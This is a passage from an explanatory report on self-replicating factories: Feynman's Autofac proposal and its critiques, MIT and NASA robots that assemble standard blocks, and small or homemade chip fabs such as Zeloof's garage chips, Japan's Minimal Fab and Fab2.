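Whitworth built on the work of his former employer Henry Maudslay, according to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*. The Linda Hall Library credits Maudslay with surfaces true to a thousandth of an inch (0.025 millimeters) and Whitworth with surfaces a hundred times flatter. The method can miss an error, according to *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, because three plates with the same saddle-shaped twist can also fit each other. Turning one plate by 90 degrees exposes the twist.

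Gingery's lathe uses another geometric method. The headstock, which holds the spinning end of the work, needs a hole exactly parallel to the ways. The builder sets up a temporary spinning cutter and slides the headstock along the ways onto it. Even if the cutter is slightly crooked, the hole comes out parallel, because the headstock can only move along the ways. The builder then mounts the cutter in the finished headstock and slides the tailstock, which supports the other end of the work, onto it. This bores the tailstock's hole in line with the headstock's. On a 12-inch test bar, vtsteam measured a taper of less than half a thousandth of an inch.

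*Robots That Generate Planarity Through Geometry* (Kowalewski, Alrashed and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a new mechanism, with rods joined so that when one point moves over a sphere, another moves across a flat plane. In three small versions, the rod lengths were off by an average of 0.142 millimeters, but the motion was flat to 0.016 millimeters, about nine times better. One version, made of hand-cut wooden dowels, deviated from flat by less than the usual tolerance for computer-controlled machining. The builders could also correct the rods without measuring them, by testing whether copies of the rods closed into loops. The mechanism is too flexible for milling, but a self-copying shop could use one to inspect its parts.

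### Feynman's Autofac

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024) proposes a machine shop in a metal box one meter on each side, weighing about 50 kilograms. Feynman named it the Autofac, after the machine in an early science fiction story. To copy itself, it would take in a 60-kilogram kit of steel castings, electronics and other parts. It would first build a second box against its own back door, then spend about a month filling it with machines. In between, it could make custom metal parts for sale.

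A two-armed robot 30 centimeters tall would move around inside the box, tending a computer-controlled mill and lathe. It would also use a grinder, an oven for hardening steel, a press, and equipment for rolling sheet, drawing wire, winding motors and making ball bearings. Many of the tools would have no motors of their own. For example, the robot would work the press by pulling a lever, which saves a motor and its controls.

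Most of the software would run in a distant data center. An AI model that handles images and language would guide the arms and decide what to do next. Ordinary planning software would keep track of thousands of tasks, and existing programs would turn each part's design into tool movements. When the AI got stuck, it would request help from a person. Feynman suggested training the AI on metalworking books, machinists' videos and recordings of people operating the arms remotely while explaining their decisions.

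By weight, the inputs would be 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels, abrasive powder, furnace clay, welding tips, paint and all the electronics. Feynman got these proportions by scaling down the whole American economy rather than adding up a parts list. He called the non-steel supplies a "starter pack" weighing about a kilogram, but in a 60-kilogram kit that is only enough for the last 2 percent. The lubricant and cutting fluid would weigh another 3.6 kilograms.

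### Testing the five-week estimate

Feynman estimated that a machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in a shop. He then adjusted for the Autofac's smaller size, continuous work and clumsiness:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 year, or about five weeks

He got the machinist-year by subtracting the cost of the steel from the price of the machines and treating the rest as wages. A professional machinist agreed with the result. Counting profit and transport as wages makes the estimate too high, and so does including work on castings and electronics that would arrive finished. But the price also reflects the efficiency of specialized factories, which makes the estimate too low, and this effect could easily be larger. A bearing factory grinds thousands of balls at a time, while the Autofac would make small batches with an attachment on its grinder.

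The factor of 1/5 comes from geometry. If every length shrinks to a fifth, there is 1/125 as much metal to remove. The cutter takes a slice with 1/25 of the area, so at the same cutting speed it finishes in a fifth of the time. The spindle has to turn five times faster to maintain that cutting speed, and a tolerance of 0.025 millimeters becomes 0.005. Shrinking does not speed up the AI's decisions or the search for a fault's cause. Feynman pointed out that motors and ovens do not scale down well.

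This factor is also why he chose such a small box. Jackson Wagner, a commenter on the proposal, argued that on Earth a seed could fill several container ships and include more efficient equipment. Feynman replied that a full-size robot shop would take 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years there would be 100 tonnes of full-size shops, compared with 50,000 tonnes of Autofacs.

A machinist works about 2,000 hours a year, and a year has 8,766 hours. The factor of 1/4 therefore assumes that the Autofac works 91 percent of the time, which leaves little time for breakdowns. The factor of 2 for clumsiness is a guess. The table shows how much the result changes under other assumptions, which are only illustrative.

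| Assumption changed | Time per copy | Machines after one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 weeks | About 1,000 |
| The shop takes two machinist-years | 10 weeks | 32 |
| Half the work goes no faster at small scale | 16 weeks | 10 |
| The machines run half the time | 9 weeks | 45 |
| The robot takes ten times as long as a person | 26 weeks | 4 |
| All four | 5.5 years | 1 |

None of these changes is extreme, so five weeks is better read as an optimistic case than as a central estimate.

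### A billion Autofacs on Baffin Island

Feynman proposed putting the first Autofac on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, which has iron ore, constant wind and only 15,000 people. Outsiders would supply everything at first. After a year, the Autofacs would begin building wind turbines and a steel mill, and would then need only starter packs. At ten doublings a year, their numbers would grow as follows.

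| Time | Autofacs | Starter packs used | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024 | 1 tonne | 3 megawatts |
| 2 years | 1 million | 1,000 tonnes | 3 gigawatts |
| 3 years | 1.1 billion | 1.1 million tonnes | 3.2 terawatts |

The lubricant would add nearly 4 million tonnes by the third year. The Autofacs would also need half of all their starter packs during the last five weeks, or about 15 million a day. Each pack contains processors, radios and cameras, much like a smartphone, and factories worldwide ship only about 3 million smartphones a day. Even at $500 each, a billion packs would cost $500 billion.

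Power would also limit the number of Autofacs. Each would use 3 kilowatts continuously, so a billion would need nearly as much electricity as the whole world uses now. Feynman thought the 400,000 square kilometers available would be enough, but each square meter would have to supply 7.5 watts, and large wind farms usually average no more than 2 or 3. The island's wind might therefore support a few hundred million Autofacs, which would still be a very large industry.

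The steel mill is the least developed part of the plan. It would use hydrogen to turn iron-rich rock into metal, but Feynman had not worked out how much electricity this would take. He roughly guessed that one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs, so a billion Autofacs would need about 67,000 mills.

### Cutters, alloys and motors

Several commenters thought Feynman had underestimated what a machine shop uses up. One pointed out that cutting tools wear out and are a major cost. Feynman answered that a shop can make its own cutters by shaping soft steel and hardening it with heat. When a cutter gets blunt, the shop can soften it, sharpen it and harden it again.

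Machinists did this for generations. But the high-speed steel he had in mind contains uncommon metals, as another commenter noted, and simpler tool steels wear out much faster. Modern shops mostly use carbide, which is harder and cuts several times faster than steel. The machinist-year is based on the prices of machines made with modern cutters, so each copy would take longer with steel ones.

A commenter, jbash, asked how many alloys the Autofac would need. Feynman thought about six would do, and pointed to machinists who make good parts from unidentified scrap. That is reasonable for a bracket or a shaft, but motor cores are stacks of thin, insulated plates of special steel. Factories stamp these plates out quickly, and jbash argued that milling each one would take far too long. Feynman agreed and said the Autofac would roll its own sheet, but it would also need dies to punch out the plates.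 His list of inputs also left out the special wire for the oven's heating elements.

Some of these gaps have practical solutions. Another commenter, who had worked in automated machining, suggested driving the machines with oil from one large pump, much as Open Source Ecology does with its Power Cube. This wastes energy but replaces many motors and their controllers with simpler parts. The shop would still need many imports. The same commenter listed circuit boards, plastics, lubricants, furnace linings and corrosion-resistant coatings, each of which needs its own industry.

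All the electronics would be vitamins, including the cameras, radios, processors and motor controllers. Making the chips would require a separate, much more precise factory. One critic argued that the 2 percent should be measured by manufacturing effort rather than weight, and Feynman accepted that these parts are far more valuable per kilogram than steel. The critic thought that an Autofac with imported electronics and a human operator had been technically possible for decades, but not competitive with ordinary factories. Others argued that replacing plastics and carbide with steel would waste resources, but Feynman was willing to accept that waste for faster copying.

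### Accuracy after thirty generations

A commenter asked whether an Autofac could make a drill bit as accurate as its own, to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. Suppose each copy's errors were 10 percent larger than its parent's. After the population had doubled 30 times, the average machine would be about 15 generations from the original, and its errors would be about four times as large. In the longest line of descent, which would be 30 generations, errors would grow about 17-fold.

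Feynman replied that toolmakers solved this problem between 1750 and 1840, and that each Autofac would use their methods to restore the lost accuracy. The robot could rub surfaces flat with abrasive powder, sight along an edge to see if it was straight, or press a part against a flat plate and look for light underneath. He had forgotten to list the powder and added it after another commenter asked about it.

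The history of toolmaking supports him, and vtsteam's lathe shows that even a beginner can use some of these methods. But the methods took hours of scraping, which the five-week estimate would have to include. They also make surfaces flat and parallel without ensuring that parts are the correct size. An Autofac with a ruler 1 percent too long could make parts that fitted each other but not imported electronics. A small steel gauge in every starter pack would solve this cheaply.

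### The people who tend automated machines

The best evidence against the plan came from the commenter who had worked in automated machining. Their former employer had spent more than a decade trying to remove people from its machining cells, in which robots load machine tools and other machines clean and measure the parts. The cells often ran for six hours or more without help. But once or twice a shift, a worker had to replace the worn cutting edges and then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to the right size. These adjustments alone could take 6 to 25 percent of an eight-hour shift.

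Other problems were less predictable. Long metal chips sometimes tangled and had to be cleared every 15 minutes. Dirt on a part caused a false measurement, which led to a wrong correction and one or two ruined parts. Two robots failed because badly routed wires had bent too many times. The company's self-driving carts sat unused for more than ten years. Even so, the cells produced more than manual workers did, and the company made a lot of money.

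Feynman replied that robot arms could do most of these jobs, and that programmers could fix each software fault once and copy the fix to every Autofac. He admitted that the plan would fail if the number of problems needing human help grew as fast as the number of machines. To keep the human workload constant, problems per machine would have to halve every five weeks, an improvement he called "a hope and only a hope." If a thousand people each solved one problem a day, each of a billion Autofacs could need help only once every 2,700 years. Shared learning could reduce repeated mistakes, but worn parts and broken wires would keep creating work.

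How capable the AI would have to be is also unclear. Feynman thought in one reply that AI below human level would be enough, but in another he called the plan infeasible unless the AI was near or above general human ability. The commenter from the machining company estimated that designing reliable hardware and software would take 100 to 1,000 years of effort by top engineers, and thought AI engineers would be the real breakthrough. Feynman also expected many years of work, and left it to someone else to start the company.

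### What AI could do in machine shops by late 2026

AI has improved most at the parts of the job done on a computer. One commenter had objected that language models could not follow a long list of tasks, but newer models are much better at this. *The Future of Machining* (Brooks, June 2026) described AI as becoming fundamental to programming computer-controlled machine tools. *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, 2026), an article contributed by a software vendor, reported that AI could speed up price quotes, improve scheduling and produce reliable quality reports. It also raised the question of who is responsible for critical tasks.

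Investors are betting on more automation. Hadrian (2026), an American company that builds highly automated factories, announced $1.37 billion in new funding in August. Dina (2026) reported in *Hadrian raises $1.37bn at a near-$8bn defence valuation* that this valued the company at $7.87 billion, nearly five times its value in January. Daws (2026) reported in *CloudNC aims to accelerate AI supply chain machining* a smaller investment of $20 million in CloudNC's AI for precision machining. Neither investment is evidence of how long a factory can run alone.

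Machinists still have a place in these shops. Brooks (2026), in *The Evolving Role of Machinists in Autonomous Manufacturing Environments*, wrote that AI and simulated copies of machines were speeding up work but required new skills from staff. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, emphasized AI, simulation, cybersecurity and servicing machines before they fail as priorities for unattended production. No one has yet built an Autofac, which would also have to do its own repairs, using arms small enough to work inside a one-meter box.

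## Robots that assemble themselves from standard blocks

An Autofac would need tools for many kinds of parts, from ball bearings to motor windings. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the Center for Bits and Atoms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants to use fewer kinds of parts. If every robot is made from a few kinds of standard blocks that all join in the same way, one simple robot can build another just by putting blocks in the right places. In 2019 The Robot Report quoted his ultimate goal, an "assembler that can assemble itself out of the parts that it's assembling."

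### Digital materials and proteins

Gershenfeld's group builds with what it calls digital materials, small sets of standard blocks that join only in fixed positions and can come apart for reuse. Langford's doctoral thesis from the group, *Discrete Robotic Construction* (2019), compares the blocks to amino acids. Cells build proteins from about 20 kinds of amino acid. These share a common backbone, so one machine, the ribosome, can link them in any order.

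A ribosome adds only about one to 20 amino acids a second, and gets roughly one in 10,000 wrong. But ribosomes make the proteins for more ribosomes, and a fast-growing bacterium may contain 72,000 of them. This is how a human body can end up with around 10²⁶ amino acids.

The comparison is limited for seed factories because a ribosome joins amino acids but does not make them. It also contains a lot of RNA, which the cell makes by a different process, so it could not copy itself from amino acids alone.

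### How the blocks correct the robot's aim

NASA has used the same idea to design structures that robots could build in space. Gregg, Catanoso and colleagues, in *Ultra-light, strong, and self-reprogrammable mechanical metamaterials*, published in January 2024, describe blocks called voxels, which are open frames about 30 centimeters across. One robot carries a voxel over the outside of the structure, a second puts it in place, and a third crawls through the inside and fastens it. The voxel reaches its exact position in four steps:

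1. The second robot sets the voxel down within 1.78 centimeters and 3 degrees of the right position.
2. The fastening robot extends through the open face of the voxel. Guides shaped like skis push the face sideways until it is within 0.1 millimeters of its proper place.
3. Claws grip the new voxel and its neighbor and pull them together, closing a gap of up to 1.34 centimeters.
4. The robot turns the fasteners, which squeeze the two faces together until their matching features seat.

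Each assembly step only has to leave an error small enough for the next one to correct, so the robot that places the voxel can be more than a hundred times less accurate than the finished joint. Each grip on a voxel also returns the robot to a known position, so it can keep track of where it is by counting steps, without cameras.

Langford's blocks are only a few millimeters long but work in a similar way. Their slots have sloping edges that can guide in a part up to 0.19 millimeters off target. An earlier assembly machine by Langford had a flexible mount that let its tool shift up to half a millimeter to line up with the blocks already in place.

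Fixed positions also make mistakes easier to detect, because a block is either seated or not. NASA's robots check whether their grippers have closed and whether each fastener is tight enough. If a check fails, the robot can try again. The fastening robot can also unfasten a voxel so that another robot can move it, as Gregg and colleagues demonstrated. Langford's machine could not take apart what it had built, because pulling on the top block might detach one further down.

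As with the Autofac's ruler, none of this corrects an error that all the parts share, so the robots can be crude only because the factory makes the blocks precisely. If a mold makes every block 0.1 percent too long, a row of 1,000 will be one block too long.

### Langford's motor and walker

Langford built a motor from five types of block: rigid nodes, rigid struts, flexible struts, coils and magnets. A current through a coil pushes it about a millimeter past a magnet, and the flexible struts bend like hinges, so the moving frame needs no bearings. Two coil-and-magnet pairs, set at right angles, move a small tip in a circle. The tip catches the grooves of a slider and pushes it one step at a time.

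The motor moved the slider at up to 25 millimeters a second, with a peak force of 30 millinewtons, about the weight of a 3-gram object. A second layer of blocks raised the peak force to 70 millinewtons. Langford then added magnetic feet to make a walker 15 millimeters long, which climbed a steel wall at 36 millimeters a second. A gripper made from the blocks could pick up other blocks. Wires connected these machines to a separate computer and power supply.

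To build the motor automatically, Langford made a tabletop machine that picks up blocks and presses them together. It assembled the motor's 32 blocks in 8 minutes, or one every 15 seconds, faster than an experienced person. Someone first had to lay out the blocks for it, and the machine itself had an ordinary frame and off-the-shelf motors.

At 15 seconds a block, one machine would need about 475 years to place a billion blocks. Suppose an assembler were made of 200 blocks and could copy itself at the same speed, which would take 50 minutes. If each copy did the same and the supply of blocks kept up, the assemblers would together contain a billion blocks after about 19 hours.

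Langford's walker is far too weak to become such an assembler. Pressing a node into place takes about 50 newtons, a thousand times the force of one coil and magnet. A stronger motor would not be enough, because the magnetic feet hold with only about 2 newtons and the walker would push itself off the surface. Levers could multiply the force, but each by only about ten, so the walker would need three in a row. Langford also suggested redesigning the joints to need less force, for example by using clips.

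### When to copy and when to build

The group's next design used magnets to hold larger blocks together. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes a hollow cube 10 centimeters wide that weighs 65 grams and passes power and data to its neighbors. Other blocks contain a motorized joint, a gripper, or a small computer and battery. The group built the blocks and one robot, which moves like an inchworm, but tested self-copying and teams of robots only in simulation. The larger robots exist only as drawings.

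In the simulation, a robot copies itself by fixing a gripper and a control block to the structure, then building the rest of the new robot outward from them. If it built the copy lying flat, the magnets would hold the copy down. Once complete, the new robot can walk away.

Copying helps because a single robot spends more of its time walking as the structure grows. A cube L blocks wide contains L³ blocks, and the average trip is proportional to L, so one robot needs time proportional to L⁴. With L robots, the time is proportional to L³, and it falls to L² if larger robots also carry clusters of blocks that smaller ones have put together. With both changes, doubling the cube's width makes the job take 4 times as long, compared with 16 times for a single robot.

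A central program decides how many robots to make. For each robot, it considers whether the robot should work on the structure, copy itself or make a larger robot. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues call these options build, reproduce and evolve. The program picks the plan with the lowest total time for making the robots and building the structure.

As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose a job would take one robot 1,000 steps, making a copy takes 100 steps, and all the robots copy themselves at once. If they double k times before starting the job, the total time is 100k + 1,000/2ᵏ steps.

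| Robots | Steps spent copying | Steps spent building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| 4 | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| 8 | 300 | 125 | 425 |
| 16 | 400 | 63 | 463 |

The best plan here is to stop at eight robots. A bigger job would justify more copies, as long as there were enough blocks to build them.

Abdel-Rahman and colleagues simulated teams building a cone 16 blocks high, with up to four robots of each of three sizes. The best teams placed 9 to 80 percent more blocks per robot than a single robot did. Adding more robots to these teams always sped up construction, but each robot achieved less. The researchers did not simulate whether the half-built cone could bear the robots' weight.

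### NASA's 256-voxel shelter

In the largest physical test, three NASA robots built a shelter that NASA describes as roughly the size of a shed. Gregg and colleagues report that the robots started with five voxels already in place and added 256 more in 4.2 days of running time, or one every 24 minutes.

The robots added 20,000 cubic millimeters a second, which is faster by volume than most 3D printing, but the voxels are nearly all empty space. By weight, the robots added about 0.7 kilograms an hour, roughly five times as fast as the commercial printers that Metzger and colleagues considered for the Moon. Neither figure includes the time it took to make the voxels.

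People loaded each voxel onto the first robot by hand and wrote the building plan in advance. They did not steer the robots, but they often had to step in when something went wrong.

| Task | Operations | Mechanical faults | Faults that needed hands-on help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying voxels | 14,185 | 218 | 118 |
| Placing voxels | 478 | 10 | 7 |
| Moving inside the structure | 711 | 46 | 30 |
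| Fastening voxels | 596 | 33 | 7 |
| **Total** | **15,970** | **307** | **162** |

A person therefore had to handle a robot about once every 37 minutes, even though about 99 percent of operations needed no such help. To build a shelter with an average of only one intervention, the robots would have to be about 160 times more reliable. These counts leave out communication failures and tangled cables. Gregg and colleagues traced many of the faults to a support that cracked and belts that slipped, and have since redesigned both. In a separate simulation, three teams of robots built a tower by following paths planned by software.

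### Where the blocks come from

*Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, a 2020 review, found that self-reproducing robots typically need people to supply at least the building blocks. This is still true of the MIT design. If its simulated copying worked in practice, the robot would have full closure of assembly, meaning that it could assemble a copy by itself. But it makes none of its own parts, so its parts closure is zero by number, mass or value, and each kilogram of new robot would require a kilogram of imported blocks.

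RepRap has the opposite problem. It prints some of its own parts but needs a person to assemble them. Robots that could do the assembly would save that labor, but robots built from blocks would still need vitamins, because every block has to be supplied from outside.

Langford's thesis shows how much equipment it takes to make even a small set of blocks.

| Block | Materials and bought parts | How Langford made it |
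|---|---|---|
| Nodes and rigid struts | Bronze sheet | Cut with sparks from a thin wire |
| Flexible struts | Bronze and plastic film | Cut and glued in layers |
| Coil | Copper wire, composite core, bronze connectors | Milled the core and wound the wire by machine |
| Magnet | Metal core, bought rare-earth magnets | Cut the core and glued in the magnets |
| Logic and control | Circuit board, bought chips | Soldered the chips to the board |

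Conducting blocks are the most developed. Their joints have a resistance of only about a thousandth of an ohm, even after 500 uses. One of Langford's machines used conducting and insulating blocks to build simple electronic components, including two small capacitors in 20 minutes. The magnetic blocks also work well, but only because they contain finished magnets.

The group has not made a working semiconducting block. Langford tried to build a transistor from parts that press together, made "very little progress", and decided to mount an ordinary transistor on a block instead. The 2022 robot also depends on bought motors, batteries and microcontrollers, and a commercial firm made its circuit boards.

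NASA's voxels are simpler, each with six faces of plastic reinforced with carbon fiber. Each face cost $7.43 to mold, so the faces for the whole shelter would cost about $11,400. The robots that place the voxels are separate machines with bought motors and computers, so they could not build more robots from voxels.

They could not build the molding machine from voxels either. The machine forces melted plastic into shape at pressures of tens of megapascals or more, thousands of times what a structure of these voxels can withstand. NASA's 2025 summary of the project still describes structures that robots would build from "a set of packed parts". The only use it gives for lunar soil is as bulk material for a kind of concrete.

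### What standard blocks cost in performance

Light structures lose little from being built from blocks. Gregg and colleagues crushed cubes made of 27 voxels. Each cube weighed about 8 kilograms and held more than 9,000 newtons, about the weight of a small car. The fasteners broke before the frames did. For a large, light object such as a telescope support, block structures are competitive with ordinary carbon-fiber trusses.

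Voxels are poorly suited to machine tools, which have to be compact and rigid. A block of solid steel is about 760 times as heavy as the same volume of voxels, but about 180,000 times as stiff. A lathe with a voxel frame would bend far too much to cut accurately.

Langford's coil and magnet produce about twice as much force per kilogram as a larger commercial actuator of the same type, but less than half as much per unit volume. These figures overstate their performance because they leave out the wiring and supports the parts would need. The complete motor is also inefficient, since only one of the four movements in each step pushes the load. Its flexible hinges could also wear out. In a positioning arm that Langford ran continuously, a hinge failed after 16 hours, or 1.16 million cycles, though it was carrying an unusually heavy sideways load.

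For computing, Langford proposed blocks that each carry a tiny commercial processor. Together, about 40 of them would match the clock cycles per second of one core of an Intel i7-8700 desktop chip, on less than 1 percent of its power. But the Intel chip has six cores, and each can complete several instructions per cycle. The 40 blocks would therefore do at most a sixth of its work, and lose more time passing data to each other.

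### What the researchers still have to do

Langford listed three remaining steps toward an assembler that builds assemblers: putting the control circuits inside the machine, aligning the walker's steps exactly with the grid of blocks, and reducing the force the joints require. The magnetic blocks of 2022 largely solve the last problem, but Abdel-Rahman and colleagues say that stronger structures will need stiffer joints. They also want smaller units of motor power and control software that does not rely on one central computer. In 2022 MIT News reported Gershenfeld's view that a fully autonomous self-replicating system was still years away.

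These steps would complete the assembly side. As for making the parts, MIT News reported in 2019 that the team planned to build Langford's five blocks from smaller, more basic ones. A robot might then build its own coils from conducting and insulating pieces. Such a coil would probably be weaker than a wound one, because its many joints would add resistance and take up space that copper could fill. The smallest pieces would still have to come from a factory, and the control blocks would need chips.

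## Small and homemade chip factories

RepRap, the Autofac and the MIT robots all need chips from outside, and in Metzger and colleagues' lunar plan, chips are among the last things the industry becomes able to make. An ordinary chip factory, or fab, would make a poor seed because a large one can cost $20 billion. Several groups have tried to make chips for much less.

A chip is a small piece of silicon crystal with transistors and wiring on its surface. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others, the source and the drain. A thin layer of glass separates the gate from the silicon.

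### Sam Zeloof's garage chips

Sam Zeloof was a high-school senior when he made a chip called the Z1 in his parents' garage in 2018. Jeri Ellsworth, another amateur, had already made transistors and simple logic gates at home, but she had wired them together by hand. Zeloof used photolithography, the industry's method of printing circuits with light, as he explains in Zeloof's *Second IC :)*. The basic cycle has five stages:

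1. **Oxidize.** He heated the silicon in steam until a layer of glass 0.5 to 0.8 micrometers thick grew on it.
2. **Pattern.** He coated the glass with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and projected an ultraviolet image onto it. A developer washed away the exposed parts.
3. **Etch.** Hydrofluoric acid dissolved the glass wherever the film was gone, opening windows to the silicon.
4. **Dope.** In a furnace, boron spread into the silicon through the windows. The boron changes how the silicon conducts, forming the source and drain.
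5. **Deposit metal.** He coated the chip with aluminum in a vacuum chamber and etched away all but the wires.

The Z1 needed four masks, one image for each layer, to define the doped areas, the thin glass under the gates, the openings for electrical contacts, and the metal. Including cleaning, baking and inspection, the process had 66 steps and took about 12 hours.

The finished chip had six transistors, arranged as two simple amplifiers. Its gates were about 175 micrometers long, more than twice the width of a typical human hair. The yield, the share that worked, reached 80 percent at best, and even chips made on the same day could behave very differently.

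By 2019 he had made gates shorter than 5 micrometers, but his aluminum-gate transistors needed more than 10 volts to switch on. In 2021 he made the Z2's gates from polysilicon, which is silicon made of many small crystals. The new transistors switched on at 1.1 volts, low enough to work with ordinary 3.3-volt electronics.

Each Z2 has 100 transistors in a 10-by-10 grid, with gates 10 micrometers long. The transistors share connections that make them easy to measure, but they do not form a computer. Intel used the same kind of technology for its first processor, the 4004, which had 2,200 transistors by Zeloof's count. Zeloof reported putting 1,200 on one piece of silicon, but they belonged to 12 separate test chips.

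A processor would also need a much better yield. Of 15 Z2 chips, Zeloof knew of one that worked completely and two in which about 80 percent of the transistors worked. He had not finished testing, so the true yield may have been higher. Suppose one chip in 15 works and transistors fail independently. If p is the chance that a transistor works, then

p¹⁰⁰ = 1/15, so p ≈ 0.973

About one transistor in 37 fails. The chance that all 2,200 transistors of a 4004 would work is 0.973²²⁰⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. For half of the processors to work, at most about one transistor in 3,200 could fail, an 85-fold improvement. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips without defects than this calculation suggests, but the process would still have to become far more reliable.

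### What he salvaged and what he bought

Zeloof listed only five pieces of equipment for the Z2: a hotplate, a tube furnace, a lithography setup, a microscope and a vacuum chamber for depositing metal. He built the lithography machine around an old Nikon microscope and used a digital projector instead of glass masks. A supporter donated a machine for attaching wires to the chips. He got some of his chemicals from household products, including hydrofluoric acid from rust remover and boric acid from roach killer.

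Zeloof's most important purchase was the silicon. He bought 25 wafers, each 200 millimeters across, on eBay for $45. The manufacturer had already covered them with 10 nanometers of glass for the gates and 300 nanometers of polysilicon. Hackaday reported that Zeloof credited these wafers for the simplicity of his process. He didn't have to deposit the polysilicon himself, which usually requires silane, a toxic and explosive gas. The layers also protected the silicon, so he could skip the strong acids he had used to clean the Z1.

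He considered the coated wafers a short-term workaround and hoped to deposit his own polysilicon with the help of a laser. The wafer itself would have been harder to replace, because single-crystal silicon grows only on an existing crystal, and manufacturers first have to purify the silicon to less than about one impurity atom per billion.

Photoresist was also hard to get. It can cost $8,000 a gallon, and suppliers would not ship it to a home. Zeloof spent about two weeks trying to make an early type that Kodak had developed in the 1950s, but he said the work was incomplete.

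A seed factory would save very little freight by importing wafers instead of finished chips. A 200-millimeter wafer weighs about 53 grams and has room for about 13,000 chips the size of the Z2, which is 2.4 square millimeters. The same number of finished chips would weigh about as much. A factory that imports wafers can choose its own circuits and make them quickly, but it still depends on a very specialized supplier.

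Other amateurs have continued this work. In *Making RAM At Home In Your Own Semiconductor Fab*, Posch (April 2026) described a hobbyist's attempt to make memory cells in a shed. But in *Making LEDs In The Home Fab*, Beckendorf (2026) considered most amateur projects to be demonstrations rather than workable chips.

Hobbyists who want a useful chip can design one and have a commercial fab make it, sharing the cost of a production run with other customers. *You Can Make A Microprocessor That's All Your Own* (List, 2026) credits services such as Tiny Tapeout with great progress in making this affordable. Another service, wafer.space, advertised 1,000 custom chips for $2,000 to customers who booked early (*Budget silicon manufacturing*). Its process makes features of about 180 nanometers, less than a fiftieth the size of the Z2's.

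### Japan's Minimal Fab

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has developed a more professional small fab. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) sets a target of one-thousandth of the investment in a conventional large fab. The Minimal Fab uses wafers half an inch across. Each tool is a cabinet 29 centimeters wide, 45 deep and 144 high.

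A conventional fab keeps whole halls almost free of dust, since one speck can ruin a transistor. The Minimal Fab protects only the wafer, which travels between tools in a sealed container, so people can work in an ordinary room. Yokogawa, which sells and installs the system, says in *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* that the tools print circuits with an array of tiny movable mirrors instead of masks. An engineer can change a design on a computer and have new chips in a few days.

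Yokogawa puts the initial investment at a few hundred million to several billion yen, or roughly $2 million to $30 million. That is close to a thousandth of the cost of a $20 billion fab, although the vendor's figure comes without a list of the tools included.

The system has made working circuits. In *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019), Japan's space agency, JAXA, reported making a chip with about 1,000 transistors. The chip contained a four-bit shift register, a circuit that passes bits along a row, and it returned the bits correctly after four clock cycles. One of JAXA's circuit designers ran the automated tools without needing special skills in chipmaking. In 2021 Yokogawa made a similar chip in its own laboratory and confirmed that all of its roughly 1,000 transistors worked after packaging.

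These chips have ten times as many transistors as the Z2 and use a better type of circuit. The Z2 has only one kind of transistor, while the Minimal Fab makes two complementary kinds, a combination called CMOS that uses very little power when it is not switching.

Small wafers limit how much the fab can produce. A half-inch wafer has 1/576 of the area of the 300-millimeter wafers used in large fabs. Suppose a large fab processes 50,000 wafers a month. For the same money, someone could buy 1,000 Minimal Fabs, but each would have to finish a wafer every 90 seconds, day and night, to produce the same area of chips. Yokogawa recommends the system for prototypes, training and small orders, including the very few chips a spacecraft needs.

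In November 2026 the system's promoters announced its latest version, mobileFab, a teaching laboratory in a container carried by truck. *Japan puts chipmaking labs inside trucks with mobileFab* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a response to Japan's shortage of semiconductor engineers. Students will use three machines to print the wiring on a wafer, but a fixed laboratory can make the transistors beforehand, according to GeekRadar's *Japan’s mobileFab puts a chipmaking lesson on a truck* (2026). The truck therefore carries only part of a fab, so its small size is weak evidence of how small a complete one could be.

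### Fab2's plan to mass-produce fabs

In 2022 Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded Atomic Semi, which changed its name to Fab2 in July 2026 and moved its headquarters to Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* describes a plan that closely resembles a seed factory. Fab2 designs and builds all its own tools, down to the pumps, valves, gas lines and vacuum chambers. It aims to combine them into small fabs and then mass-produce the fabs in what it calls a "fab fab". Customers would be able to get a prototype chip in hours.

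The company has a 120,000-square-foot headquarters in Austin, a 30,000-square-foot site in nearby Lockhart for the fab fab, and its original site in San Francisco. In September 2026 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $3.7 billion, according to Simplify's *Fab2*, a profile on a job board. As of that month, Fab2 had not disclosed any revenue, yields, customer volume or number of fabs shipped, according to the profile.

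Tom's Hardware treats Zeloof's garage chips as proof that the idea works, and says their features were roughly 300 nanometers. Zeloof's own account gives much larger sizes, 10 micrometers for the Z2 and just under 5 micrometers for his smallest gates. It also says his projector could theoretically resolve less than 250 nanometers, but a working transistor requires more than sharp optics. The garage chips are good evidence that Zeloof can build tools cheaply, but weak evidence that a company can build hundreds of reliable fabs.

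Even if Fab2 succeeds, its fabs will fall well short of full closure. Making a pump in-house requires metal, machine tools and motors, and making chips requires wafers, photoresist and pure gases. A useful test would be whether one of its fabs could make the chips that control its own tools.

### InchFab and student fabs

InchFab, an American company founded by engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, already has customers for its small fabs. In their early poster *Inchfab*, Hsing and Gould promised a set of tools for two-inch wafers that would cost less than $1 million in total. The company now uses four-inch wafers, and its systems cost $5 million to $15 million, according to TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'*. It had also tried one-inch wafers, but they were hard to buy and workers had to cut them by hand from larger ones. Small equipment is easier to design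 when it fits wafers the rest of the industry already produces.

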